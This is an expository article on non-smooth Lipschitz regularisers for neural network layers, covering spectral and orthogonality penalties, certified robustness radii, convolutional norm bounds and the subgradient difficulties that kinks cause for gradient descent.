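# Non-smooth Lipschitz regularisers for neural network layers: resisting adversarial perturbations, and why gradient methods struggle with them

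## How the norms of weight matrices limit a network's sensitivity

A Lipschitz regulariser is a term added to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises by adjusting a neural network's weights. The term grows when the weights could magnify a change in the input, so training favours weights for which small input changes cause only small output changes. Practitioners use such terms to make classifiers harder to fool and to help them perform better on unseen data. Many of the most direct versions are non-smooth, meaning that the term has no gradient at some settings of the weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses the gradient, a list of slopes, to determine which way to move each weight.

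An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network's answer wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called inputs altered in this way "adversarial examples" and found them by optimisation. For a given image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that label. Against AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which a person can hardly see. Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Testing with noise therefore reveals little about the worst case, which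 the Lipschitz constant measures.

### Stretch factors

Write an input as a vector $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and measure its size by Euclidean length $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of the squares. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for every pair } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a function of one variable is its steepest slope. The constant depends on the norms used to measure inputs and outputs, so a value quoted without them is incomplete.

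If $f$ only multiplies by a matrix $W$, then $Wx-Wx' = W(x-x')$, and the question becomes how much $W$ can lengthen a single vector. The answer is the operator norm of $W$,

$$\|W\| = \max_{r\neq 0}\frac{\|Wr\|}{\|r\|}.$$

A two-by-two matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, possibly a flattened one. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. Larger matrices behave the same way in more dimensions. A matrix stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, so for Euclidean length the operator norm equals that value and is called the spectral norm.

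The example below uses two small matrices. The diagonal matrix $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so its singular values are 2 and 0.5, and its spectral norm is 2. The one-row matrix $W_2=[1\;\;1]$ adds the two coordinates. Among vectors of length 1, its output is largest for $(0.707,\,0.707)$, which it maps to 1.414, so its spectral norm is $\sqrt2$.

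### The layer-product bound

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a fixed bias vector $b_k$, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer usually omits the activation and outputs scores.

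Now follow a perturbation $r$ through the first layer. The biases drop out at once, because

$$(W_1(x+r)+b_1)-(W_1x+b_1) = W_1r,$$

and the length of $W_1r$ is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|r\|$. ReLU comes next. Take one coordinate, with value $a$ for the clean input and $a'$ for the perturbed one. If both are positive, ReLU leaves their difference as it was. If both are negative, the difference becomes zero. If one is positive and the other negative, ReLU moves the negative one up to zero, which brings the two closer together. In no case does the difference grow, so the length of the whole difference vector cannot grow either, and ReLU contributes a factor of at most 1.

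The second layer receives a difference no longer than $\|W_1\|\,\|r\|$ and lengthens it by at most $\|W_2\|$. Repeating the step for all $K$ layers gives the layer-product bound:

$$\|f(x+r)-f(x)\| \;\le\; \|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\;\|r\|.$$

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, derive the same inequality in a way that makes its slack easier to see. Near any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the ReLU step multiplies by a diagonal matrix $D$ with ones for the units that are on and zeros for the rest. A two-layer network is then locally the single matrix $W_2DW_1$. Its spectral norm is the network's sensitivity at that input, and the product $\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|$ is only an upper bound on it.

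Other components need their own factors. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Over twenty layers, the GELU factors multiply to more than 11. A skip connection, which adds a block's input back to its output, contributes a factor of 1 plus the block's own constant. Standard dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the derivation above does not apply to transformers that use it.

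Put the two example matrices together, with a ReLU between them and an output bias $b$:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\,2x_1)+\max(0,\,0.5x_2)+b.$$

The layer-product bound is $2\times1.414=2.83$. The units have only four combinations of on and off, so we can find the true constant by checking the gradient's length in each. With both units on, the slopes are 2 and 0.5, and the length is $\sqrt{4.25}=2.06$. The length is 2 with only the first on, 0.5 with only the second on, and 0 with both off. The true constant is therefore 2.06, and the bound is about 37% too high.

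The excess arises because $W_1$ stretches most along the first axis, while $W_2$ responds most to the diagonal, so no single perturbation can get the maximum amplification from both layers. The same mismatch can occur between any two consecutive layers, and the gap can be much wider in real networks than in this toy example.

### From a bound to a certified radius

A bound on $L$ becomes useful once one compares it with how decisively the network has answered. Consider a two-class network with a single signed score $s(x)$, positive for one class and negative for the other. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the sign cannot flip as long as $L\varepsilon<|s(x)|$. The certified radius, the size of perturbation below which the answer provably cannot change, is

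$$\frac{|s(x)|}{L}.$$

Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant may stand in for $L$. The certificate stays valid and merely shrinks.

The example needs a negative output bias, because otherwise the score could never fall below zero and there would be only one class. With a bias of $-3$, which does not affect $L$, the input $(1.75,\,1)$ gets the score $3.5+0.5-3=1$. The layer-product bound certifies a radius of $1/2.83=0.35$, and the true constant certifies $1/2.06=0.49$. The larger radius is exact at this input, because the change $(-0.47,\,-0.12)$, of length 0.49, brings the score down to zero. Perturbations of length between 0.35 and 0.49 therefore cannot change the class, but the layer norms alone are not enough to prove this. At other inputs, even the true constant can give too small a radius. At $(2,\,-3)$ the score is again 1, but the second unit is off, so an attacker needs a change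 of length 0.5.

With several classes the network outputs a vector of scores $F(x)$ and picks the class with the highest. The margin $M(x)$ is the gap between the score for the right class, $c$, and the highest other score. Suppose a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the score vector by $d$; then $\|d\|\le L\varepsilon$. The gap between class $c$ and a rival $j$ changes by $d_c-d_j$. For a given length of $d$ the worst case is that the whole change goes into these two scores in equal parts, with $d_c=-\|d\|/\sqrt2$ and $d_j=+\|d\|/\sqrt2$, and the gap then shrinks by $\sqrt2\,\|d\|$. So the margin falls by at most $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, and the certified radius is

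$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this version in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They also gave a variant that replaces the last layer's contribution to the product, $\sqrt2\,\|W_K\|$, with $\|w_c-w_j\|$, which is never larger. Here $w_c$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the two scores. The factor $\sqrt2$ is specific to Euclidean length. If we instead measure perturbations and scores by their largest coordinate, each score can move by $L\varepsilon$ independently and the factor becomes 2.

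*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) obtains its guarantee by dividing the difference of two scores by the largest slope of that difference within a ball around the input. The guarantee is exact for a linear classifier. It can also improve where the network is nearly flat, unlike a guarantee based on a single global $L$. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper's local bounds on the slope were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. However, the computation grows quickly with depth, whereas the layer-product bound needs one norm per layer.

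A certified radius of this kind shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A network that is confidently wrong at some input will get a certificate for its wrong answer. The radius also depends only on the ratio of the margin to $L$. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten increases both the margin and the Lipschitz constant tenfold, so the radius does not change. Small norms therefore improve robustness only to the extent that the margins do not shrink with them. At the extreme, a network with all its weights at zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives every input the same answer.

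### Penalising the norms

The proposal to control these norms during training goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples. To find where in a network the instability could arise, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each weight layer of AlexNet. For each of the three fully connected layers, the bound was the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is enormous, so they took the Fourier transform of the filters and found the largest matrix norm over all frequencies. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones.

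The product of these numbers is about 790,000, even though none looks alarming alone, and that excludes the network's normalisation layers. A certified radius with this product in the denominator is practically zero. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that they exist. Given the point about rescaling, "small" has to mean small compared with the margins. They suggested penalising each layer's bound, hoping to improve performance on unseen data.

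Yoshida and Miyato later turned this into a training objective, with the same hope. In their version, training minimises

$$\text{average loss on the training data} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|^2,$$

where $\|W_k\|$ is the spectral norm. The second term is the regulariser, a term that favours weights with a wanted property, and the number $\lambda$ sets its weight against the first. With $\lambda$ at zero the norms are free to grow. With $\lambda$ very large the cheapest solution is the useless network with zero weights.

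### Why a maximum has kinks

The absolute value $|x|$ is the simplest example of the difficulty with such a term. Its slope is $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ to the right, and it has no slope at zero. A point such as this one, where a function is continuous but has no gradient, is called a kink, and a function with kinks is non-smooth.

Mathematicians have a stand-in for the missing gradient. A number $g$ is a subgradient of a convex (bowl-shaped) function $f$ at the point $x$ if the straight line through $(x, f(x))$ with slope $g$ never rises above the graph:

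$$f(y)\ge f(x)+g\,(y-x)\quad\text{for all } y.$$

For functions of many variables, $g$ is a vector and the line becomes a plane. Where $|x|$ has a slope, that slope is the only subgradient. At zero, every line through the origin with a slope between $-1$ and $1$ never rises above the graph, so the subdifferential, the set of all subgradients, is the interval $[-1,\,1]$. An algorithm that reaches zero has to pick one of these subgradients, and only $g=0$ would show that the point is the minimum.

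The function $|x|$ has a kink at $x = 0$ because it equals the larger of $x$ and $-x$. Both of these are smooth, but $|x|$ switches from one to the other at $0$, where they are equal.

The operator norm is also defined as a maximum, because an adversary can choose the worst direction. For Euclidean length, it is the largest singular value. For perturbations measured by their largest coordinate, it is the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix. Penalties on these norms can have no gradient where the two largest singular values or row sums tie, and squaring the norm, as Yoshida and Miyato do, doesn't remove these kinks. Training is likely to come near such ties often, because the penalty acts only on the largest singular value or row sum and pushes it down towards the next one.

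## Choosing the regulariser: which norm, and smooth or non-smooth

A penalty on a weight matrix can push its operator norm down towards zero, or it can pull all the singular values towards 1. Both kinds come in smooth and non-smooth versions. They also differ in what they cost to compute and in the perturbations they guard against. The matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 2.92 and 0.68, will serve to compare them.

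### A norm for each kind of perturbation

For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the limit on amplification is the spectral norm, here 2.92. If an attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to 1, the worst change is $(1,1)$, because its signs match those of the first row, which has the largest sum of absolute values in $W$. The output changes by $W(1,1)=(3,2)$, and its largest entry, 3, equals that row sum. If the attacker may instead make changes whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the worst choice is to change only the second coordinate. The output then changes by $W(0,1)=(2,2)$, whose entries add up to 4, the largest column sum of absolute values.

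In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) work with all three norms. Computing the row and column sums takes one pass over the matrix entries, whereas the spectral norm needs an iterative method.

Choosing the wrong norm can greatly weaken a robustness guarantee. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and changing each by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of Euclidean length $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon\approx55\,\varepsilon$. A guarantee against Euclidean perturbations of length up to $r$ therefore covers changing every value by at most about $r/55$.

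The row-sum norm has kinks at ties and wherever an entry of the largest row is zero, since $|w|$ has a kink at zero. Our $W$ has a zero only in its second row, which is not the largest, so the gradient exists at $W$. It is 1 for both entries of the first row and 0 for both entries of the second. The column-sum norm behaves the same way. Apart from ties, the spectral norm has a kink only at $W=0$.

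The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is 3 for this matrix. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values ($8.53+0.47=9$), so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Its square is the standard smooth penalty, known as weight decay. The Frobenius norm can greatly overestimate how much a matrix amplifies its input. The 100-by-100 identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10.

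### The squared spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato penalise $\tfrac12\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. Squaring removes the kink at zero but not the kinks where the two largest singular values are equal. For example, the penalty on the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(a,b)$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, is half the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$. At $a=b=1$, raising $a$ increases the penalty at a rate of 1, but lowering $a$ leaves it unchanged because $b$ is still 1. The two slopes differ, so the penalty has no gradient there.

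When the largest singular value is unique, the gradient of the spectral penalty is $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, where $v_1$ is the unit vector that $W$ stretches most and $u_1$ is the unit vector in the direction of $Wv_1$. A gradient step of size 0.1 on this penalty alone lowers the largest singular value of our $W$ from 2.92 to 2.63 and leaves the other at 0.68. The same step of weight decay shrinks both, to 2.63 and 0.62. Yoshida and Miyato preferred the spectral penalty because a matrix that shrinks its input in all directions may lose information the network needs.

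Computing all the singular values at every training step would be too slow, so they estimate $\sigma_1$, $u_1$ and $v_1$ by power iteration. This starts with any vector $v$ of length 1 and multiplies it by $W$. The length of $Wv$ is the current estimate of $\sigma_1$, and its direction is the estimate of $u_1$. Multiplying $Wv$ by $W^\top$ and rescaling the result to length 1 gives the next $v$. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of $v$ along a principal direction by the square of that direction's singular value. For our $W$, the part along the top direction grows by a factor of 18 relative to the other in each round. Starting from $(1,0)$, the successive estimates of $\sigma_1$ are 1, 2.86 and 2.92.

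The weights change little between training steps, so Yoshida and Miyato keep the last $v$ and run only one round per step. The method converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close. Its estimate never exceeds the true norm, because multiplying a unit vector by the weight matrix gives a vector no longer than $\sigma_1$. An underestimate is acceptable for a penalty, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

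Their experiments from 2017 compared four ways of training image classifiers: no regulariser, weight decay, adversarial training (which mixes in images altered to raise the loss), and the spectral penalty with $\lambda=0.01$. They tested each method on four combinations of network and dataset, with batches of 64 and of 4,096 images. With the large batches, the spectral penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four cases. For DenseNet, a network with many connections between layers, it reached 69.7% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, against 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% without a regulariser. With the small batches, weight decay gave the best accuracy in two of the four cases, including DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where it reached 71.8% against 70.9% with the spectral penalty.

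The spectral penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. For DenseNet with large batches, the smallest gap after test accuracy had passed 63% was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 23.5 for the unregularised network. All these accuracies are for unaltered images, so they are evidence about generalisation, not resistance to attack. Yoshida and Miyato also measured sensitivity, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The size of this gradient on test images grew during training along with the accuracy gap, but its size on training images was a poor predictor of the gap.

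They argued that ties between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are not a concern because numerical errors keep the two from ever being exactly equal. But they also plotted the singular values of a DenseNet weight matrix and found that the spectral penalty had made the spectrum flat, while the other training methods left it steep. The penalty therefore makes near-ties common, even though exact ties may be rare.

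### Pulling the singular values towards 1

When the columns of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix $I$, and all singular values are 1. The deviation from this state in the example is

$$W^\top W-I=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a column, minus 1. The first column has squared length 1, and the second has squared length 8. The off-diagonal entries are the inner product of the two columns, which would be zero if they were perpendicular.

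The Parseval penalty is the sum of the squares of these entries, $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2=0+4+4+49=57$. Its name comes from *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), which uses its own update rule to keep weight matrices close to orthonormal. For a square or tall matrix, the penalty equals $\sum_i(\sigma_i^2-1)^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. It is a polynomial in the weights, so it is smooth, and its gradient is $4W(W^\top W-I)$.

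The non-smooth versions replace the squared norm with a different measure of the same deviation. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018) proposed two in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* The first is the largest absolute entry of $W^\top W-I$, here 7. It stands in for the mutual coherence of $W$, the largest absolute cosine between two different columns (0.71 in the example). The second is the spectral norm of $W^\top W-I$, which equals the largest $|\sigma_i^2-1|$, here 7.53. Bansal and colleagues call it SRIP, for spectral restricted isometry property, and estimate it with two rounds of power iteration.

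A third version sums the absolute values of all entries, which gives 11 here. Massart, in *Orthogonal regularizers in deep learning*, compares it with the others, in squared form. She also warns that in this literature $\|W^\top W-I\|_\infty$ means the largest entry, not the operator norm that the symbol usually denotes. For our matrix that operator norm, the largest row sum, is 9.

| Penalty | Formula | Value for $W$ | Matching perturbation measure | Kinks | Cost for an $m\times n$ matrix |
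|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | $\sigma_1$ | 2.92 | Euclidean length | $W=0$; ties for the largest singular value | about $2mn$ multiplications per round of power iteration |
| Half the squared spectral norm | $\tfrac12\sigma_1^2$ | 4.27 | Euclidean length | the same ties, but not $W=0$ | as above |
| Largest row sum | $\max_i\sum_j\lvert w_{ij}\rvert$ | 3 | largest coordinate | ties between rows; zeros in a largest row | one pass over the entries |
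| Largest column sum | $\max_j\sum_i\lvert w_{ij}\rvert$ | 4 | sum of absolute changes | ties between columns; zeros in a largest column | one pass over the entries |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_{ij}w_{ij}^2}$ | 3 | Euclidean length, as an upper bound | $W=0$ | one pass over the entries |
| Parseval penalty | $\Vert W^\top W-I\Vert_F^2$ | 57 | Euclidean length | none | about $mn^2$ multiplications |
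| Entrywise sum | $\sum_{ij}\lvert(W^\top W-I)_{ij}\rvert$ | 11 | Euclidean length | wherever an entry of $W^\top W-I$ is zero | about $mn^2$ |
| Largest entry (mutual coherence) | $\max_{ij}\lvert(W^\top W-I)_{ij}\rvert$ | 7 | Euclidean length, loosely | orthonormal columns; ties between entries | about $mn^2$ |
| SRIP | $\sigma_1(W^\top W-I)$ | 7.53 | Euclidean length | orthonormal columns; ties between deviations | about $mn^2$, or $2mn$ per round without forming $W^\top W$ |

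The example matrix sits exactly on a kink of the entrywise sum, because its first column has length 1.

These deviations do not limit amplification equally well. If SRIP has the value $\delta$, no singular value exceeds $\sqrt{1+\delta}$, which gives exactly 2.92 in the example. The same formula holds when $\delta$ is the entrywise sum, but the bound is looser, at $\sqrt{12}=3.46$. When $\delta$ is the largest entry, it must first be multiplied by the number of columns, so in a layer with 500 columns, a largest entry of only 0.01 still allows a spectral norm of up to $\sqrt{6}=2.45$.

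Massart shows that the penalties also have different minimisers when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The matrix $W$ is then wide, and its columns cannot all be perpendicular, just as three arrows in a plane cannot, so $W^\top W-I$ never reaches zero. The Parseval penalty is smallest when the rows are orthonormal, so it still pushes all singular values of the layer to 1. SRIP is smallest for any matrix with singular values between 0 and $\sqrt2$, so each wide layer can amplify by up to 1.41, and ten such layers by up to 32. Applying SRIP to $WW^\top-I$ instead restores the target of 1.

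When a layer has one more input than outputs, the entrywise sum favours a weight matrix with orthonormal rows and one column of zeros, so the layer discards one input. Massart compares this to the lasso, a form of regression whose absolute-value penalty sets some coefficients exactly to zero. The largest-entry penalty instead favours columns of equal length at equal angles, such as three arrows 120 degrees apart.

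### Why anyone would want a kink

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$. The training loss alone would put it at 1.3, and the regulariser should bring $w^2$ to 1. Compare an absolute and a squared penalty, both with $\lambda=0.2$:

$$\tfrac12(w-1.3)^2+0.2\,|w^2-1| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(w-1.3)^2+0.2\,(w^2-1)^2.$$

With the absolute penalty, the slope of the objective just above $w=1$ is $-0.3+0.4=0.1$, so moving up increases the objective. Just below, the slope is $-0.3-0.4=-0.7$, so moving down increases it too. The minimum is therefore exactly at $w=1$. For the squared penalty, setting the slope to zero gives $0.8w^3+0.2w-1.3=0$, so the minimum is at $w\approx1.105$.

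The results differ because the penalties have different slopes near the target. The absolute penalty's slope stays near 0.4 as $w$ approaches 1, which is enough to overcome the loss's opposing slope of 0.3. The squared penalty's slope is $0.8\,w\,(w^2-1)$, which shrinks to zero as $w$ approaches 1, so the two slopes balance before $w$ reaches the target. Making $\lambda$ ten times larger moves the squared penalty's solution only to 1.017, and a hundred times larger to 1.002. The absolute penalty reaches the target for any $\lambda$ of at least 0.15. Below that it also falls short, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the minimum is at 1.083.

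Small deviations from a norm of 1 compound over many layers. If each layer has a norm of 1.105 instead of 1, the layer-product bound for twenty layers is 7.4 instead of 1.

The location of a penalty's kinks determines which conditions it can enforce exactly. The entrywise sum has a kink wherever two columns are perpendicular or a column has unit length, so it can make some pairs exactly perpendicular while others remain far from it. Squaring the whole sum, as in Massart's version, keeps these kinks except at full orthonormality.

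Penalising the operator norm can make the largest singular values exactly equal. Suppose the loss is again half the squared distance, now from singular values of 1.3 and 1.2, and the regulariser is $0.1\,\sigma_1^2$. Penalising only the first value would reduce it to 1.083, below the second. But $\sigma_1$ is always the larger of the two, so the minimum has both at 1.136. The flat spectrum in Yoshida and Miyato's experiment is consistent with this. Because the tie is at the minimum itself, we can't rely on rounding errors to prevent it.

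Whether exactness helps a real network is a separate question. Bansal and colleagues compared the penalties on three convolutional networks. Their error rates on CIFAR-100 test images, in percent, were:

| Penalty | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | ResNeXt 29-8-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.42 | 20.50 | 18.53 |
| Parseval | 25.01 | 18.56 | 17.59 |
| Largest entry | 25.43 | 18.90 | 17.62 |
| SRIP | 25.14 | 18.19 | 16.99 |
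| Half the squared spectral norm | not tested | 19.08 | 17.27 |

SRIP did best on two networks, but the smooth Parseval penalty came close and did best on the third. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the Parseval penalty is easier to optimise because its gradient is continuous, while SRIP and the largest-entry penalty lead to non-smooth problems. The comparison with the squared spectral norm may favour SRIP, because Bansal and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ for that norm, ten times the value in Yoshida and Miyato's paper.

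Exactness cannot explain SRIP's lead, because no penalty was holding the singular values at 1 by the end of training. Bansal and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ in stages and set it to zero after 120 passes through the training data, with at least 80 still to go. As they observe, the penalties seem to have helped mainly early in training.

Another of their results shows how much such comparisons depend on $\lambda$. When they added the row version, $\|WW^\top-I\|_F^2$, to the Parseval penalty, the error on ResNeXt rose from 17.59% to 19.78%. Massart proves that the row and column versions differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient, and adding one to the other is equivalent to doubling $\lambda$. The 2.2-point increase must therefore come from the stronger penalty or from chance, rather than from making the rows orthogonal, which was their explanation.

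Later work gives a further reason not to pursue orthonormality for accuracy. In the Parseval penalty for our $W$, the length of one column contributes 49 of the 57. *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead penalises column lengths and the cosines between columns separately, where the columns correspond to the filters of a convolutional layer. This brought the filters closer to orthonormality than earlier penalties did and improved accuracy in fairly shallow networks, but the accuracy gains shrank sharply in deeper ones.

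The smooth Parseval penalty is a sensible first choice for accuracy on ordinary data. The case for a non-smooth penalty is stronger when the layer norms have to reach a particular value, as they do for certifying the network.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies small filters, with the same weights, at every position in an image. Its input and output are stacks of number grids called channels, such as the three colours of a photograph. Yoshida and Miyato arrange the weights in a matrix with one row per output channel and penalise its spectral norm. Bansal and colleagues reshape the weights in a similar way.

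The reshaped matrix describes how one patch of the image produces the output at one position. The layer works on many overlapping patches, so a change to one pixel affects several outputs. For example, the one-dimensional filter $(1,1,1)$ adds each value to its two neighbours. As a one-row matrix, it has spectral norm $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, but it triples every value of a long constant signal except at the ends, so the norm of the layer is close to 3. For the filter $(0,1,0)$, which copies the signal, both norms are 1, so no fixed factor converts the norm of the reshaped matrix into the norm of the layer.

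Cisse and colleagues bound the discrepancy. With a one-dimensional filter of width $2k+1$, each input value appears in at most $2k+1$ patches, so the layer's norm is at most $\sqrt{2k+1}$ times that of the reshaped matrix. By the same reasoning, the factor for a 3-by-3 filter on an image is at most 3. Any error is in the unsafe direction: the reshaped matrix's norm can underestimate the layer's norm but never overestimate it, because the layer can amplify a single patch by the full norm of the reshaped matrix. In the worst case, the bound for sixteen such layers would be too small by a factor of $3^{16}$, or about 43 million.

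Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen single filters and found very different values each time. They instead run power iteration on the layer itself, replacing multiplication by $W$ with a convolution and multiplication by $W^\top$ with the transposed convolution that training already uses to pass gradients backwards. This avoids building the layer's enormous matrix and automatically accounts for padding and the step between filter positions.

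Perturbations measured by their largest coordinate cause no such trouble. When the filters move one position at a time, the layer's norm is

$$\max_i\sum_j\|F_{ij}\|_1,$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the filter from input channel $j$ to output channel $i$ and $\|F_{ij}\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute weights. This is just the largest row sum of the reshaped matrix. Exchanging the roles of $i$ and $j$ gives the column-sum norm.

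For the spectral norm, Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) derived a bound without power iteration in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*. The matrix of a one-dimensional convolution has the same number all along each diagonal, which makes it a Toeplitz matrix. Away from the edges, the convolution scales a wave of frequency $\omega$ by the size of

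$$f(\omega)=\sum_h k_h\,e^{ih\omega},$$

where $k_h$ are the filter weights and $i$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit. The largest value of $|f(\omega)|$ is an upper bound on the spectral norm. For the filter $(1,1,1)$ we get $f(\omega)=1+2\cos\omega$, with a maximum of 3 at $\omega=0$. The exact norm, with zeros beyond the ends of the signal, is 2.92 for a signal of length 10 and 2.996 for length 50.

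An image filter has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, and a layer has a filter for each pair of output channel $o$ and input channel $c$. The full bound is

$$\|W\|\le\sqrt{\sum_o\;\max_{\omega_1,\omega_2}\sum_c|f_{oc}(\omega_1,\omega_2)|^2}\,,\qquad f_{oc}(\omega_1,\omega_2)=\sum_{h_1,h_2}k_{o,c,h_1,h_2}\,e^{i(h_1\omega_1+h_2\omega_2)}.$$

For each output channel, this finds the pair of frequencies at which all input channels together can have the greatest effect. It then combines the output channels as if a single input could achieve all these maxima at once.

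That last step still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be loose. For example, a layer that copies 64 channels unchanged has norm 1, but the formula gives $\sqrt{64}=8$. Araujo and colleagues tested the bound's tightness on kernels with a single channel on one side, so their results do not show this problem. In those tests, the gap between the bound and the true norm was as low as 0.012 for images 50 pixels wide and below 0.0004 at 224 pixels.

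They estimate the maxima by evaluating the functions on a 10-by-10 grid of frequencies. The true maximum may lie between grid points, but for a 3-by-3 filter it is at most 25% above the largest grid value. On 32-by-3-by-3 kernels from a trained network, the grid estimates averaged 98.4% of the true norm and took 0.63 milliseconds. Ten rounds of convolutional power iteration reached 97.2% in 4.93 milliseconds. Both fall slightly short of the norm, so a certificate based on the grid estimate would need the 25% correction.

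Araujo and colleagues penalise the sum of the logarithms of the layer bounds. This sum equals the logarithm of the product of the bounds, so it addresses Gouk and colleagues' criticism that Yoshida and Miyato penalised a sum of layer norms when the Lipschitz bound is a product. Together with adversarial training, the regulariser raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong gradient-based attack from 42.6% to 45.7%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.4% to 80.8%. With power iteration in place of the Toeplitz bound, accuracy under attack was 43.4%.

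Newer methods give better estimates of the spectral norm. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) computes successively tighter upper bounds on this norm. For our small matrix, the Frobenius norm gives an upper bound of 3. The square root of the Frobenius norm of $W^\top W$ gives a tighter one, 2.923, and multiplying the new matrix by its own transpose again brings the bound closer to the spectral norm, 2.921. On the convolutional layers of ResNet18, a common image classifier, this method was more precise than the Toeplitz bound and took a similar time. It assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) derives a bound from the spectral norm of the four-dimensional array of filter weights. This bound does not depend on image resolution, and it is more accurate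 than earlier bounds that share this property.

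## Why gradient descent struggles at the kinks

Gradient descent relies on smooth functions having exactly one gradient at each point, and on that gradient shrinking near a minimum so that the steps shorten automatically. Norm penalties have neither property at a tie, and minimising them tends to lead to ties.

### Subgradients of the two norms

When the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is unique, the spectral norm of $W$ has the gradient $u_1v_1^\top$, which is the gradient of the squared penalty without its factor $\sigma_1$. At a tie, $W$ stretches more than one direction by $\sigma_1$. The subgradients are then exactly the convex combinations of the matrices $uv^\top$, where $v$ is any unit vector that $W$ stretches by $\sigma_1$ and $u=Wv/\sigma_1$. *Characterizations of minimal Hermitian completions via moments and subdifferentials* (2026) attributes this formula to Watson.

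If $r$ singular values tie, we can write the whole subdifferential as

$$\{\,U_rMV_r^\top : M \text{ has no negative eigenvalues and } \operatorname{tr}M=1\,\}.$$

The columns of $V_r$ are $r$ perpendicular top directions, and the columns of $U_r$ are the matching output directions. $M$ is a symmetric $r\times r$ matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 1. *Best approximants relative to a C$^*$-subalgebra, joint numerical range and subdifferentials* (2026) gives the same kind of description for a tied largest eigenvalue. It also gives the slope in any direction $H$ as the largest inner product $\langle G,H\rangle$ (the sum of the products of matching entries) over all subgradients $G$.

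The matrix $W=\mathrm{diag}(1.7,\,1.7)$ stretches every vector by 1.7. Its subgradients include $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ and every mixture $\mathrm{diag}(p,\,1-p)$. Lowering only the first entry corresponds to the direction $H=\mathrm{diag}(-1,0)$. The largest inner product of $H$ with a subgradient is 0, from $G=\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, so the norm does not fall. Lowering both entries at the same rate, with $H=-I$, gives an inner product of $-1$ with every subgradient, so the norm falls at rate 1.

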